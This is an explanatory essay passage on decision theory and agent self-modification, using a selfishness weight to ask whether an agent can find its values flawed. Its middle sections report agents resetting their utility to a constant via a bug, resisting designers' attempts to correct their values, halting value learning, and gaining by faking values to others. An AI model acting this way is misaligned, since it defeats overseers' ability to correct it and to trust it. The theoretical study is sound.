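# Can an Agent Judge Its Own Values to Be Flawed? Self-Modification, Ideals and the Measurement of Selfishness

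## What does it mean for an agent to find fault with its own values?

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Its values are whatever it ultimately aims for. People usually revise their values slowly and without a plan, while a program that can edit its own code could in principle replace its values in one step. But if an agent uses its values to tell better from worse, it isn't obvious what it could use to judge that those values are bad.

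Philosophers have discussed this question since at least David Hume in the eighteenth century, and more recently it has also been asked about artificial agents that can redesign themselves. Selfishness is a convenient test case because the thought "I care too much about myself" is familiar to most people, and because selfishness can be measured with a very simple model.

### Utility functions, goals and self-modification

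The standard model of a rational agent gives it a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome so that the agent prefers the outcome with the higher number. Agents rarely know for certain what will follow from an act. So the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the act, and adds up the results:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

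The sum is the act's *expected utility*, and according to the theory, the agent should choose the act for which it is highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, rain or not. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would rank in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would come to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it to 4, so the walker should leave it. The choice therefore depends on the gaps between the utilities as well as their order, but not on the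 overall scale, so multiplying every utility by 100 or adding 7 to each would not change it.

Utility in this sense measures preference, which need not be selfish. A parent who would die to save their child has a utility function like anyone else. The theory also provides no test of whether a preference is a good one to have; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes it as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate. Even this minimal account has critics. The encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) lists four sources of trouble: infinite value, goods that can't be ranked on a common scale, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

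A *final goal* is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one it pursues because that helps it reach another goal. In this example, the walker's final goal is to stay dry, and carrying the umbrella is instrumental. Nick Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an intelligent agent will constantly change its instrumental goals as it learns more. If the forecast improves, the walker leaves the umbrella at home without any change in values.

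*Self-modification* is when an agent changes its own program, including the part that holds its values. A model that an outside trainer alters has not modified itself, as Koch (2026) notes in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* Koch also separates the rules a system acts on, the mechanisms that update those rules, and the criterion that decides which updates to keep. In ordinary machine learning, these are the weights, the optimiser and the loss function. Some agents can already change their criterion in a crude way. In one experiment in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents could edit their own written values at every round, and the spread in final scores between agents with different starting values fell to a third.

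### A somewhat selfish agent

Take an agent whose utility is its own welfare plus some fraction of everyone else's:

U = own welfare + λ × others' welfare

The agent's *welfare weight*, λ, is how much it values one unit of others' welfare relative to one unit of its own. At 0 the agent is purely selfish, and at 1 it is impartial. This agent has λ = 0.2, so it will give up one unit of its own welfare only if others gain more than five. It has two options.

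| Option | Welfare to itself | Welfare to others | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 20 | 8 | 24 |

It takes A. An impartial agent would take B, and so would any agent whose weight λ is above 0.3, because 4 + 20λ is then greater than 10.

The two score columns come from different utility functions, so their scores can't be compared with each other. An agent that only wanted high scores could multiply its whole utility function by 100 and change nothing else in the world. The 24 in the last column is therefore not a reason for the agent to switch to λ = 1. The agent should decide by comparing scores within a single column.

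The model also assumes that everyone's welfare can be measured on one scale and added up. If utility only records each individual's preferences, there is no clear sense in which Alice's 10 equals Bob's 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of interpersonal utility comparisons. The formula also combines different motives in one weight. The encyclopedia reports a proposal by the economist Amartya Sen that a person's psychology needs three rankings: narrow self-interest, self-interest widened by sympathy (it hurts to watch someone else suffer), and commitments that may go against both. A weight of 0.2 could stand for a little sympathy or a little commitment.

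### Faulty beliefs, faulty decisions, faulty values

Suppose the agent has taken A and wonders whether it made a mistake. The mistake could be in its beliefs, its way of deciding, or its final values.

Mistaken beliefs are the easy case. Suppose option B would have brought others 40 units, not 20. Then B was worth 4 + 0.2 × 40 = 12, and A was the wrong choice by the agent's own values, with λ still at 0.2. The agent can also have reason to check its beliefs before it discovers an error. If it thinks 20 and 40 are equally likely, it expects 4 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 from B, the same as from A. If it could find out first, it would choose A for 10 if the figure was 20 and B for 12 if it was 40, an average of 11. Finding out is worth one unit to it. Bostrom gives the general rule: information is worth the expected value of the best decisions made with it, minus the expected value of the best decisions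 made without it. In the standard model this is never negative, although the model assumes that the agent has no final preference about knowing things and that other agents can't see its inner workings. So even a quite selfish agent has reasons, by its present values, to want its mistaken beliefs corrected.

An agent's way of deciding can also be flawed by the standard of its own values. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem. A predictor offers an agent a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. The agent may take both or only the closed one. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to take both. *Causal decision theory*, which counts only an act's effects, recommends taking both, since the contents are already settled and the open box always adds $1,000.

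Suppose that agent could rewrite itself the day before the prediction, and the predictor is right about nine agents in ten, whichever way they choose. If it remains an agent that takes both boxes, it can expect 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. If it rewrites itself to take only the closed box, it can expect 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. So it would rewrite itself to get more of the money it already wanted. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that a decision theory that recommends switching to another is in some sense inconsistent, and they give Newcomb's problem as an example. One can accept this case for rewriting beforehand and still hold that taking both boxes is right once they are on the table.

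*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes a more ordinary failure of this kind, in which language models modified themselves and kept the changes on the evidence of a single test conversation, sometimes with no detectable improvement.

Hume thought criticism by reason could go no further than this. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he says that a passion, his word for anything that moves someone to act, is unreasonable only when it rests on a false supposition or when the person chooses means that won't achieve the end. If I want a piece of fruit because I think it tastes excellent, and you convince me that it doesn't, I stop wanting it. Without such an error, the understanding can neither justify nor condemn the passion. He therefore says it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. He says the same of choosing one's own total ruin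 to spare a stranger the least uneasiness, so his point isn't only about selfishness, though people usually quote it that way. In terms of the model, reason can't criticize a weight of zero, a weight in the millions, or a weight of 0.2.

Not everyone accepts this. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday, to which he is indifferent. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He has the facts right and his plans work, yet Parfit held that his preference is irrational. Bostrom retells the case without taking a side on that, observing only that such a man could be excellent at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. If Parfit is right, some final values are defective in a way that an agent will never discover through skill at pursuing them.

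Even if the agent with λ = 0.2 has true beliefs and decides well, its utility function gives it no grounds to conclude that it is too selfish. A weight of 1 would lead it to choose B, which it scores at 8, over A, which it scores at 10. The argument for *goal preservation*, the tendency of agents to keep their final goals, starts from this point. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* illustrates the tendency with Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill. To find fault with its values, the agent seems to need some other test, and something has to stay fixed during that test. Koch makes the general point that whenever a system reaches a determinate verdict on a change to itself, some criterion stays fixed for that episode, even if the system later revises it.

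To conclude that 0.2 is too low, this agent needs a standard to judge it by, which we will call its *reflective standard*. There are four main candidates.

- It could use its current values, and ask whether having a different λ would serve them better.
- It could have higher preferences, about which preferences to have, and find that 0.2 falls short of those (though one can then ask what judges the higher ones).
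- It could regard 0.2 as its estimate of an ideal weight, which might be off in the way that a belief can be off.
- It could look at everything it values and believes together, and find that 0.2 fits badly with the rest.

### Approving one's own design

An agent is *reflectively consistent* if, given the chance to redesign itself, it can approve a design like its present one. It is *reflectively stable* if it would approve only designs like its present one. An agent can be reflectively consistent without being reflectively stable. The usual example is a *satisficer*, which accepts any option whose expected utility reaches some target and does not look for the best. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains in *Reflective stability* that a satisficer will approve of building another satisficer, but may equally approve of building a maximiser, which always takes the option with the highest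 expected utility.

The discussion under Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) includes an example. A satisficer called Sally goes on a game show and tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she turns those down. Sally will accept the 9 because they are good enough, so she can expect (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5 paperclips. As a maximiser, she would hold out for the 10 and could expect 9. If her target is 8, both designs meet it in expectation and she can approve of either, so she is reflectively consistent but not stable. In the original version, her target is 9. Only a maximiser can expect to reach that, so in that game she isn't reflectively consistent either.

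Several readers objected that this depends on how one defines a satisficer. If nine paperclips are as good as ten to Sally, her utility function should rate them equally, and then she has no reason to rewrite herself. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser, with an upper limit on its utility. He and his critic eventually agreed that they differed mostly over wording.

A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, has stable values, since it will build only other paperclip maximisers, but this stability is not evidence that paperclips are worth valuing. Yudkowsky (2016) uses the term *reflectively consistent degree of freedom* for the general situation in which an agent with one property wants to keep it and an agent with a rival property wants to keep that one instead. The welfare weight seems to be an example. The agent with a weight of 0.2 scores the impartial agent's choice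 at 8 and its own at 10, while the impartial agent scores the selfish choice at 10 and its own at 24, so each would rather stay as it is. If 0.2 is too low, the agent won't discover this by checking whether it approves of its own values.

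## Why would an agent that judges by its current values refuse to change them?

The simplest reflective standard an agent could use is the set of values it already has. For example, Gandhi doesn't want people to die, so he would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill. He can foresee that if he took it, he would probably act on that desire and people would die. Assuring him that he'd be glad of the change afterwards wouldn't help, because he has to decide with his current values, and by those values it would be worse if he became a murderer, even a contented one.

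Suppose that, just before the agent with λ = 0.2 chooses between options A and B, someone offers it a pill that would set λ to 1. The agent predicts that it will choose B if it takes the pill and A if it doesn't. Its current utility function assigns 8 to B and 10 to A, so it refuses. For the same reason, an agent with λ = 1 would refuse a pill that set λ to 0.2.

The agent cares about welfare, and λ matters to it only because λ affects what it will do later. Suppose the pill raised λ only to 0.25. The agent would still choose A, since B would then score 4 + 0.25 × 20 = 9, so if this were its last choice, it would lose nothing by taking the pill. But it probably has other choices ahead. One might be an act that lowers its own welfare by 9 units and raises that of others by 40. At λ = 0.2 the act is worth 0.2 × 40 − 9 = −1, so the agent would decline, but at λ = 0.25 it is worth 0.25 × 40 −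 9 = +1, so the agent would go ahead. By its present values that is a loss of 1, which is a reason to refuse even the weaker pill. Keeping λ unchanged is therefore an instrumental goal for this agent, even though λ describes its final goals.

### From the Gödel machine to a proof

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber used this reasoning to design a self-improving program, the *Gödel machine*. The machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only once it has proved that the new code will do strictly better by its utility function. The utility function is part of the code, so the machine may rewrite that too. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, quotes Schmidhuber's conclusion that it would do so only after proving the rewrite "useful according to the present utility function". A change of values therefore has to pass the same test as any other rewrite, and most such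 changes would fail it.

Steve Omohundro extended the claim from one design to any sufficiently intelligent system in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. A goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it, so the system will try to keep its goals and protect them from interference. *Instrumental succession* explains that a "drive" here is a tendency and doesn't imply consciousness, though some readers still objected that Omohundro's talk of machines "wanting" and "trying" was anthropomorphic. Bostrom later restated the drives as part of his *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, so we can expect intelligent agents to pursue them.

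This informal version has a gap. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out, about the parallel argument for self-preservation, that what serves one of an agent's goals needn't serve its goals as a whole. Likewise, keeping a goal may serve that goal but not the whole set. Someone who wants to finish a novel and also to be a good parent might do better overall by losing interest in the novel, if the wish to write keeps distracting them from parenting. Mathematical versions of the argument for goal preservation are stronger because they concern the agent's entire utility function, which covers all its goals and the trade-offs between them.

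Hibbard's version is short enough to follow in full. His agent has a *policy*, a rule that looks at the history so far and picks two things: the next action, and the policy to use from then on. An agent that never modifies itself always picks the same policy again. The value of a policy is the utility of the present history plus the discounted value of what comes next:

value(policy, history) = u(history) + γ × expected value(next policy, next history)

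The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. Hibbard assumes that γ is constant, that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent switches policy only for a strict improvement. His Proposition 4 is that, under these assumptions, the best policy by this measure will never replace itself.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history a rival policy were strictly better. Then it must also be strictly better after some next observation. The history up to that point has the same utility under both policies, so the rival's advantage must come from the action and the successor it picks there. But the original policy, by definition, picks the action and successor with the highest value at every point, so the rival's choices can't be better.

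Hibbard notices that the same argument seems to imply that an agent would never replace its method of predicting the world with a more accurate one. But he answers that an agent can't recognize a better predictive model by making forecasts with its old one. It has to check which model fits its past observations, and his framework includes this kind of learning separately. The framework has nothing comparable for values. The agent with λ = 0.2 can check its forecast of how much others will gain from option B against what they actually gain, but none of its observations are evidence against 0.2 itself unless the agent is uncertain about its values and treats some observations as evidence about them.

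### Three ways of scoring the future

Hibbard's result depends on the agent scoring the future in a particular way. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares this method with two others that a designer could easily build by mistake.

In their model, the agent acts in a series of steps. At each step t it chooses an ordinary action in the world and also the utility function that it will have at the next step. The world responds with a *percept*, the agent's word for whatever it observes. Write h(k) for the history of actions and percepts up to step k, leaving out any record of the modifications. Each utility function gives each history a number between 0 and 1. The agent can then score a choice at step t in three ways, where the sums run over all steps k from t onwards:

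Hedonistic: Σ γ^(k−t) × E_same[ u_(k+1)(h(k)) ]

Ignorant: Σ γ^(k−t) × E_same[ u_t(h(k)) ]

Realistic: Σ γ^(k−t) × E_true[ u_t(h(k)) ]

Here u_t is the utility function the agent has now, and u_(k+1) is the one it will have just after step k. E_same is an expected value calculated as if the agent's present policy will keep choosing its actions, however it modifies itself. E_true is calculated on the correct assumption that a modified agent will follow its modified policy. So the hedonistic agent judges each part of the future by the values it will have by then. The ignorant agent judges by its present values but doesn't realise that changing itself will change what it does. The realistic agent judges by its present values and predicts its later behaviour correctly.

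The three agents would reason differently about the pill that sets λ to 1. If we ignore discounting and use the earlier scores without rescaling them to between 0 and 1, they would reason as follows.

| Agent | What it expects to do after the pill | Score with the pill | Score without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Take B, and judge it at λ = 1 | 24 | 10 | Takes the pill |
| Ignorant | Take A, and judge it at λ = 0.2 | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |
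| Realistic | Take B, and judge it at λ = 0.2 | 8 | 10 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent ends up less selfish, but only by accident, because it compared scores of 24 and 10 that came from two different utility functions. It would prefer even more a pill that gave every outcome the top score. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent can do no better than to adopt a utility function that always returns 1, which gives it a total of 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9.

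Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets its reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it reset its utility function to a constant 1. After that it has no reason to play good chess. It only needs to make sure that nobody changes the function back, and in the worst case it ends up caring only about its own survival. They regard this as the most dangerous of the failures they describe, and warn that it threatens systems built to maximise their utility at each moment, as in reinforcement learning. They distinguish it from *wireheading*, in which an agent tampers with the evidence or reward from outside but leaves its utility function alone.

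An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that it scores a plan the same whatever self-modification the plan includes, so it may or may not modify itself at any step, and could damage itself badly without foreseeing any harm. They expect this indifference in agents whose designers gave them a model of the world in which actions affect only things outside the agent.

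They prove that every policy a realistic agent might later adopt will act as well, by the agent's first utility function, as the policy it started with. The agent begins with an optimal policy. Suppose its policy is still optimal at some later step, and it considers a successor that would act badly after some percept. The agent gives every percept a nonzero probability, so this successor has a lower expected score than one that acts well, and an optimal agent won't choose it. The next policy is therefore also optimal, and the same argument applies at each later step.

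This result goes further than Hibbard's. He shows that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself, and he relies on a rule that the agent won't change itself when the scores are tied. Everitt and colleagues observe that his result holds even for ignorant agents. In their theorem, the agent may break ties in any way, and any changes it makes will be harmless, such as a rewrite that computes the same decisions faster. The theorem covers only situations that the agent's actual choices lead to, so a later policy might still have bad instructions for situations that should never come up. It also doesn't rule out the chess agent hacking the program that reports who won.

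To preserve its goals in this model, an agent must foresee what a modification will lead it to do, judge the results by its current utility function, and choose the best option by that measure. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* states informally that an entity fixated on maximising its utility function, and intelligent enough to predict that some action will alter the function, will never choose that action.

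That "never" is too strong, because the theorem also assumes what Everitt and colleagues call *modification independence*. This means that the agent's utilities and the percepts it expects may depend on what it does in the world, but not on how it modifies itself. The condition excludes an agent that objects to being rewritten regardless of the effects. It also excludes a world in which other people can see the agent's values and reward it for having different ones, because the agent might then change its values to get the reward.

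The paper calls it nearly a tautology that realistic agents do well by their first utility function, since that is what the realistic formula measures. It also lists some unwelcome results. If the designers specified the first utility function wrongly and want to fix it, the agent will resist. If they meant its values to develop as it learned, the agent will want to stop the learning. It may also stop exploring its surroundings, because exploration usually lowers expected utility somewhat. A realistic agent that really is too selfish will therefore keep its selfishness and resist anyone who tries to correct it.

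### Agents that make small mistakes

No physical agent always picks the best option. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, therefore asked what happens to the realistic agent if it is only nearly optimal. They start with an agent whose choice may fall short of the best available one by up to ε in expected discounted utility. If it can modify itself, then by step t the value it stands to lose from that point on, compared with an agent that had kept its original policy, can be as large as

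the smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ)

The second figure is the most utility that anyone could get. The first grows exponentially because of discounting. From the starting point, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ, so an agent that tolerates an error of ε today might install a successor that is far worse than that, provided most of the harm comes late. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the possible loss is 0.1 at the first step, about 0.29 at step 11 and about 0.82 at step 21. From step 45 it is at the ceiling of 10, so the successor may be achieving nothing by the original values.

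A small error could lead the selfish agent to change its values. If its choices can fall short of the best option by 2, it might take the pill that sets λ to 1, because taking it is worth 8 and the best option is worth 10. The altered agent would then make all later decisions.

This is a worst case. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent could come close to the bound, but they don't claim that a typical one would. The agent also never loses more than ε, as measured from the start with its own discounting. The deterioration matters to someone who cares about the distant future more than γ implies. The authors think designers may well care that much, since they might build in discounting only because long-term planning takes too much computation.

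Imperfect knowledge is less dangerous. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to ε at each step from the correct one, it can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 if ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9. This limit is the same with or without self-modification and doesn't grow with time. Tětek and colleagues find the same pattern for agents with slightly wrong beliefs and for agents that discount the future too steeply. All of these agents keep doing what is best by their own slightly mistaken judgement, and they don't change themselves in ways that look bad to them.

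This helps a designer who got the values almost right, because the error won't grow, but it won't shrink either. If the correct λ were 1, a perfect optimiser with λ = 0.2 would still have λ = 0.2 after a thousand opportunities to rewrite itself.

An agent that keeps its utility function might still damage its ability to serve it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, describe a "utility-learning tension" in agents that approve a change to themselves whenever it raises their immediate utility on the evidence they have. In one of their examples, a learner sorts points into two classes by fitting a polynomial, and may raise the polynomial's degree each time this improves its score. But a sufficiently flexible curve can fit almost any finite set of data, so a good fit is little evidence that the learner will classify new points correctly. Wang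 and colleagues prove that the usual guarantees of learning survive self-modification if and only if the flexibility of all the models the agent could reach has a fixed limit. They suggest that an agent should accept a change only if it improves results on separate test data by some margin and stays under a cap on flexibility.

### The timing problem

Everything so far concerns agents that score the future by their present utility function. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) question whether it would be irrational for an agent to abandon its goals. They agree that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but deny that an agent that abandons the goal makes any mistake about means and ends.

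Their argument relies on a distinction between *means-rationality*, adopting suitable means to one's ends, and *ends-rationality*, choosing the ends themselves for good reasons. Philosophers normally call means-rationality "instrumental rationality", as defined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013). An agent with ends-rationality might drop a goal that it found wasn't worth pursuing. But the instrumental convergence thesis covers any intelligent agent, whatever its goals, including agents that never evaluate their goals, so its defenders can appeal only to means-rationality.

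Suppose Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She never fails to pursue a goal she has, because there is no cake to refuse on Monday and she no longer has the goal on Tuesday. According to Southan and colleagues, the same is true of any agent that abandons a goal before the time comes to act on it.

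They set moral reasons aside. An agent that believes killing is wrong may have a reason not to turn itself into a killer, but the convergence thesis isn't supposed to depend on moral facts. Moral reasons may be part of why Gandhi's refusal seems so obviously right. Most of us think murder is wrong, but would be less sure that Ronya ought to guard her interest in cake.

Philosophers also disagree about the form of the requirement to take the means to one's ends. On the *wide-scope* view, rationality forbids the combination of having an end, believing that some means is necessary for it, and not intending that means. Someone who wants a blue wall and believes they need to buy paint can comply either by planning to buy paint or by giving up on the blue wall. On the *narrow-scope* view, someone who has the end must intend the means. Giving up the end doesn't satisfy this requirement, but the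 requirement then no longer applies. The wide-scope view fits Southan and colleagues' argument better, because it treats dropping a goal as a legitimate way of being consistent. On either view, though, we need to know whether keeping a goal is one of the means to achieving it.

A critic of the paper argues this point with a case adapted from one in the paper. Marian has the goal of painting a wall blue, which will take her two days. On the first day, she can press a button that will preserve her goal. She knows that if she doesn't press it, she'll lose the goal overnight and the wall will never be finished. She decides not to press it. Marian isn't irrational on the second day, since she no longer wants a blue wall. But the critic calls her choice on the first day textbook means-irrationality, because she still wanted a blue wall, knew she had to press the button to get one, and chose not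 to.

Southan and colleagues call this the *delay objection*. They accept that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself now of means you will need later. For example, it would be irrational for Marian to throw away her only brush on the first evening while still intending to paint the next day. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself. If Marian gives up her goal, she doesn't cause herself to fail at a goal she still has, because any failure comes after she has given it up.

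The critic replies that means-rationality depends on whether an agent takes the means it believes necessary while it has the end, not on whether it achieves the end. A painter who does everything right isn't irrational if an earthquake destroys the wall. But she is irrational if she can't be bothered to buy any paint, even if her neighbour happens to paint the wall blue for her and she gets what she wanted. On the first day, Marian has the end but doesn't take the means she believes necessary.

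This seems right, and it holds on the wide-scope view too. That view would let Marian drop the goal and then ignore the button, but here she ignores the button while she still has the goal. A program deciding whether to rewrite its goals is in the same position, because it decides before the rewrite takes effect.

Another response to the timing problem draws on the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum, who has suggested that someone can be irrational over a period of time without being irrational at any moment in it (discussed in Andreou 2023). An example might be someone who means to write a book but each day has a reasonable excuse for putting it off. If Tenenbaum is right, showing that an agent was never irrational at any one moment isn't enough to clear it of irrationality. But this helps only a little with the timing problem, because the procrastinator wants to write the book throughout, whereas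 Ronya may simply have changed her mind.

### Does the argument need a short-sighted agent?

Several readers with a background in AI objected instead that Southan and colleagues must have a *myopic* agent in mind, one that looks no further than its next step. Suppose an agent can choose between two actions, each of which makes 10 paperclips, but one also changes the agent's utility function to count cakes instead of paperclips. A myopic agent scores only the paperclips made in the present step, so it is indifferent between the two actions. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible over its whole life prefers the action that leaves its utility function unchanged, because it would make fewer paperclips once it counted cakes.

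The agent has to be extremely myopic to be indifferent to changing its goal. An agent that plans even two steps ahead has a reason to keep its goal, unless the new goal would lead it to take the same second step. Suppose an agent wants to make paperclips without killing anyone. If it had only one more step to take, and killing couldn't get it any more paperclips, it could safely drop the part about killing. Everitt and colleagues allow harmless modifications of this kind, and the selfish agent is similarly indifferent to a pill that sets λ to 0.25 just before its last choice.

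Southan answers that the argument doesn't depend on myopia. The paper concerns what rationality requires, not how agents with particular utility functions will behave. It also doesn't claim that agents would gain anything by changing their goals, as hedonistic agents would. An agent might look far ahead and judge the future by its current goal while taking into account that it won't have that goal by then. Ronya can foresee that she'll turn down cake on Tuesday and not count this as a failure, since eating cake won't be her goal then. She counts no failures whether she keeps the goal or drops it, so neither choice is a mistake.

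Some critics doubt that an agent really has a goal if it would give it up so easily. If I tell my employer that finishing a report is my goal, but don't mind whether I still want to finish it tomorrow, my employer could fairly say that I never really had the goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a more general suggestion, that some tendency towards instrumental rationality is part of having an intention or a desire. Southan defines a final goal less strictly, as anything an agent pursues for its own sake, and doesn't want to assume that a superintelligent machine would care about things as people do.

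The disagreement is partly about what the agent wants. Marian, as most people would understand her, wants the wall to be blue whether or not she still cares about it on the second day. If that is her goal, letting it lapse leads to a worse outcome by the standard of that goal. Ronya, as Southan describes her, wants never to fail at a goal she has at the time. Whether she succeeds depends on which goals she will have given herself by then, so her goal violates the condition of modification independence, and the theorem of Everitt and colleagues doesn't apply to her. Expected utility theory allows such a goal, so an agent can be perfectly consistent and have no reason to preserve its values.

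But not every goal that depends on the agent's later values has this effect. Suppose the agent with λ = 0.2 adds up its score only while it keeps its present values. If it refuses the pill and takes A, it scores 10. If it swallows the pill, the count stops before it chooses anything, and it scores 0. This agent has more reason to refuse the pill than the realistic agent, which would score 8 instead of 10 by taking it. Indifference requires a goal that counts failures but not missed successes, unlike most of the goals in this debate, such as paperclips, welfare and blue walls.

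The convergence thesis only has to hold for a wide range of goals, so it can survive some exceptions. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to ask what instrumental rationality favours if an agent's basic desires are picked at random, and found a bias towards keeping those desires. This bias is weaker than a requirement, but Omohundro's drives were also only tendencies. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If promoting a goal means making its object more likely, then pressing the button promotes Marian's goal, whatever she may want the next day.

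An agent that foresees the effects of a change and scores them by its present utility function will therefore keep its values, unless the change would be harmless or bring it some other gain. Whether it would be irrational to score the future differently is still disputed. If Southan and colleagues are right, an agent with λ = 0.2 could abandon that weight without making any error about means and ends. But they don't give it a reason to do so. Since means-rationality doesn't determine which ends to have, it would equally permit a move from 0.2 to 0 or to 1.

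## When would an agent change its values without appealing to an ideal?

The theorem of Everitt and colleagues assumes that the world responds to what an agent does and not to what it values. But people often respond to each other's values, and an agent might then serve its present values best by replacing them.

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a man whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver and promises her a large reward once she has taken him home. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does anything that he believes will be worse for him. Paying her once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows that he won't. She can tell, and he spends the night in the desert. He can't simply decide to pay, because nobody can decide to do what they know they won't do. He would have been better off as someone who keeps promises even when keeping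 them is worse for him.

According to what Parfit calls the *self-interest theory*, each person has one supremely rational aim, for their own life to go as well as possible. He calls a theory *indirectly individually self-defeating* if someone who tries to achieve the aims it sets will achieve them less well overall. The self-interest theory is self-defeating in this way for the stranded man, and Parfit thinks it probably is for most people for most of their lives. He doesn't think this refutes the theory. The aim it gives the man is a good life, not a perfectly self-interested character, so it implies he should make himself trustworthy if he can.

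The same thing can happen when no one else is involved. Parfit's Kate is a writer who believes her life goes well to the extent that she is happy, but whose strongest desire is to write good books. She often works until she collapses with exhaustion and becomes depressed. She would be happier if she worked a little less, but she would only do that if she cared much less about her books, and then her work would bore her. So even by the standard of her own happiness, she should keep a final goal other than happiness.

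### A selfish reason to raise λ

We can use the welfare weight to put numbers on this. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 units of welfare if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent gets more welfare by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are better off if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

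A purely selfish agent, with λ = 0, is about to play this game once. Its partner can read its λ, and she cooperates only if she sees that the agent would cooperate in return. If she cooperates, the agent scores 3 + 3λ by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so it will cooperate if λ is at least 2/3. If she defects, it scores 5λ by cooperating and 1 + λ by defecting, so it will cooperate if λ is at least 1/4. (This counts a tie as cooperation.)

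| Agent's λ | If the partner cooperates, the agent | If the partner defects, the agent | Welfare with a partner who reads λ | Welfare with a partner who always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 |
| From 1/4 to just below 2/3 | Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 or more | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 0 |

At λ = 0, the partner sees that the agent would take the 5, so she defects and the agent gets 1. If the agent first raises λ to 2/3 or more, both cooperate and it gets 3. So by its own selfish values, the agent should become less selfish. An agent with λ = 0.2 should too, since it values mutual cooperation at 3 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.6 and mutual defection at 1.2.

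A small increase in λ, say to 0.4, would leave the agent worse off. It would still exploit a partner who cooperated, so she would defect. The agent would then cooperate, because it would care enough about her to prefer 5 units for her and none for itself over 1 unit each. An agent that raised λ in small steps, and continued only while its own welfare was rising, would never reach 2/3.

Even the full increase can leave the agent worse off, because an agent with a high λ also cooperates with partners who always defect. It gets 0 from them instead of the 1 it would have got with its old λ. If a fraction p of its partners can read λ and the rest always defect, its expected payoff is 3p with the change and 1 without it. The change therefore raises its expected payoff only if more than a third of its partners can read λ.

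The agent would do better still if it could fake a high λ and then defect for the 5. Parfit makes the same point about promises when he says that appearing trustworthy may be better for you than being trustworthy. Suppose the partner detects a fake with probability q, and defects if she detects it. Faking then yields 5(1 − q) + q = 5 − 4q on average, which is more than 3 if q is below 1/2. So the selfish argument for really changing depends on the partner being fairly good at detecting pretence.

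### Constrained maximisation

A selfish agent might look for a change that sacrifices less of its own payoff than a high λ would. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that a rational person should become a *constrained maximiser*, who cooperates with people she recognises as similarly disposed, even when she could gain by cheating them. She doesn't cooperate with people who always defect. In the game above, a constrained maximiser would get 3 from partners who can recognise her disposition and 1 from those who always defect. In both cases, this is at least as much as an agent with any fixed λ would get.

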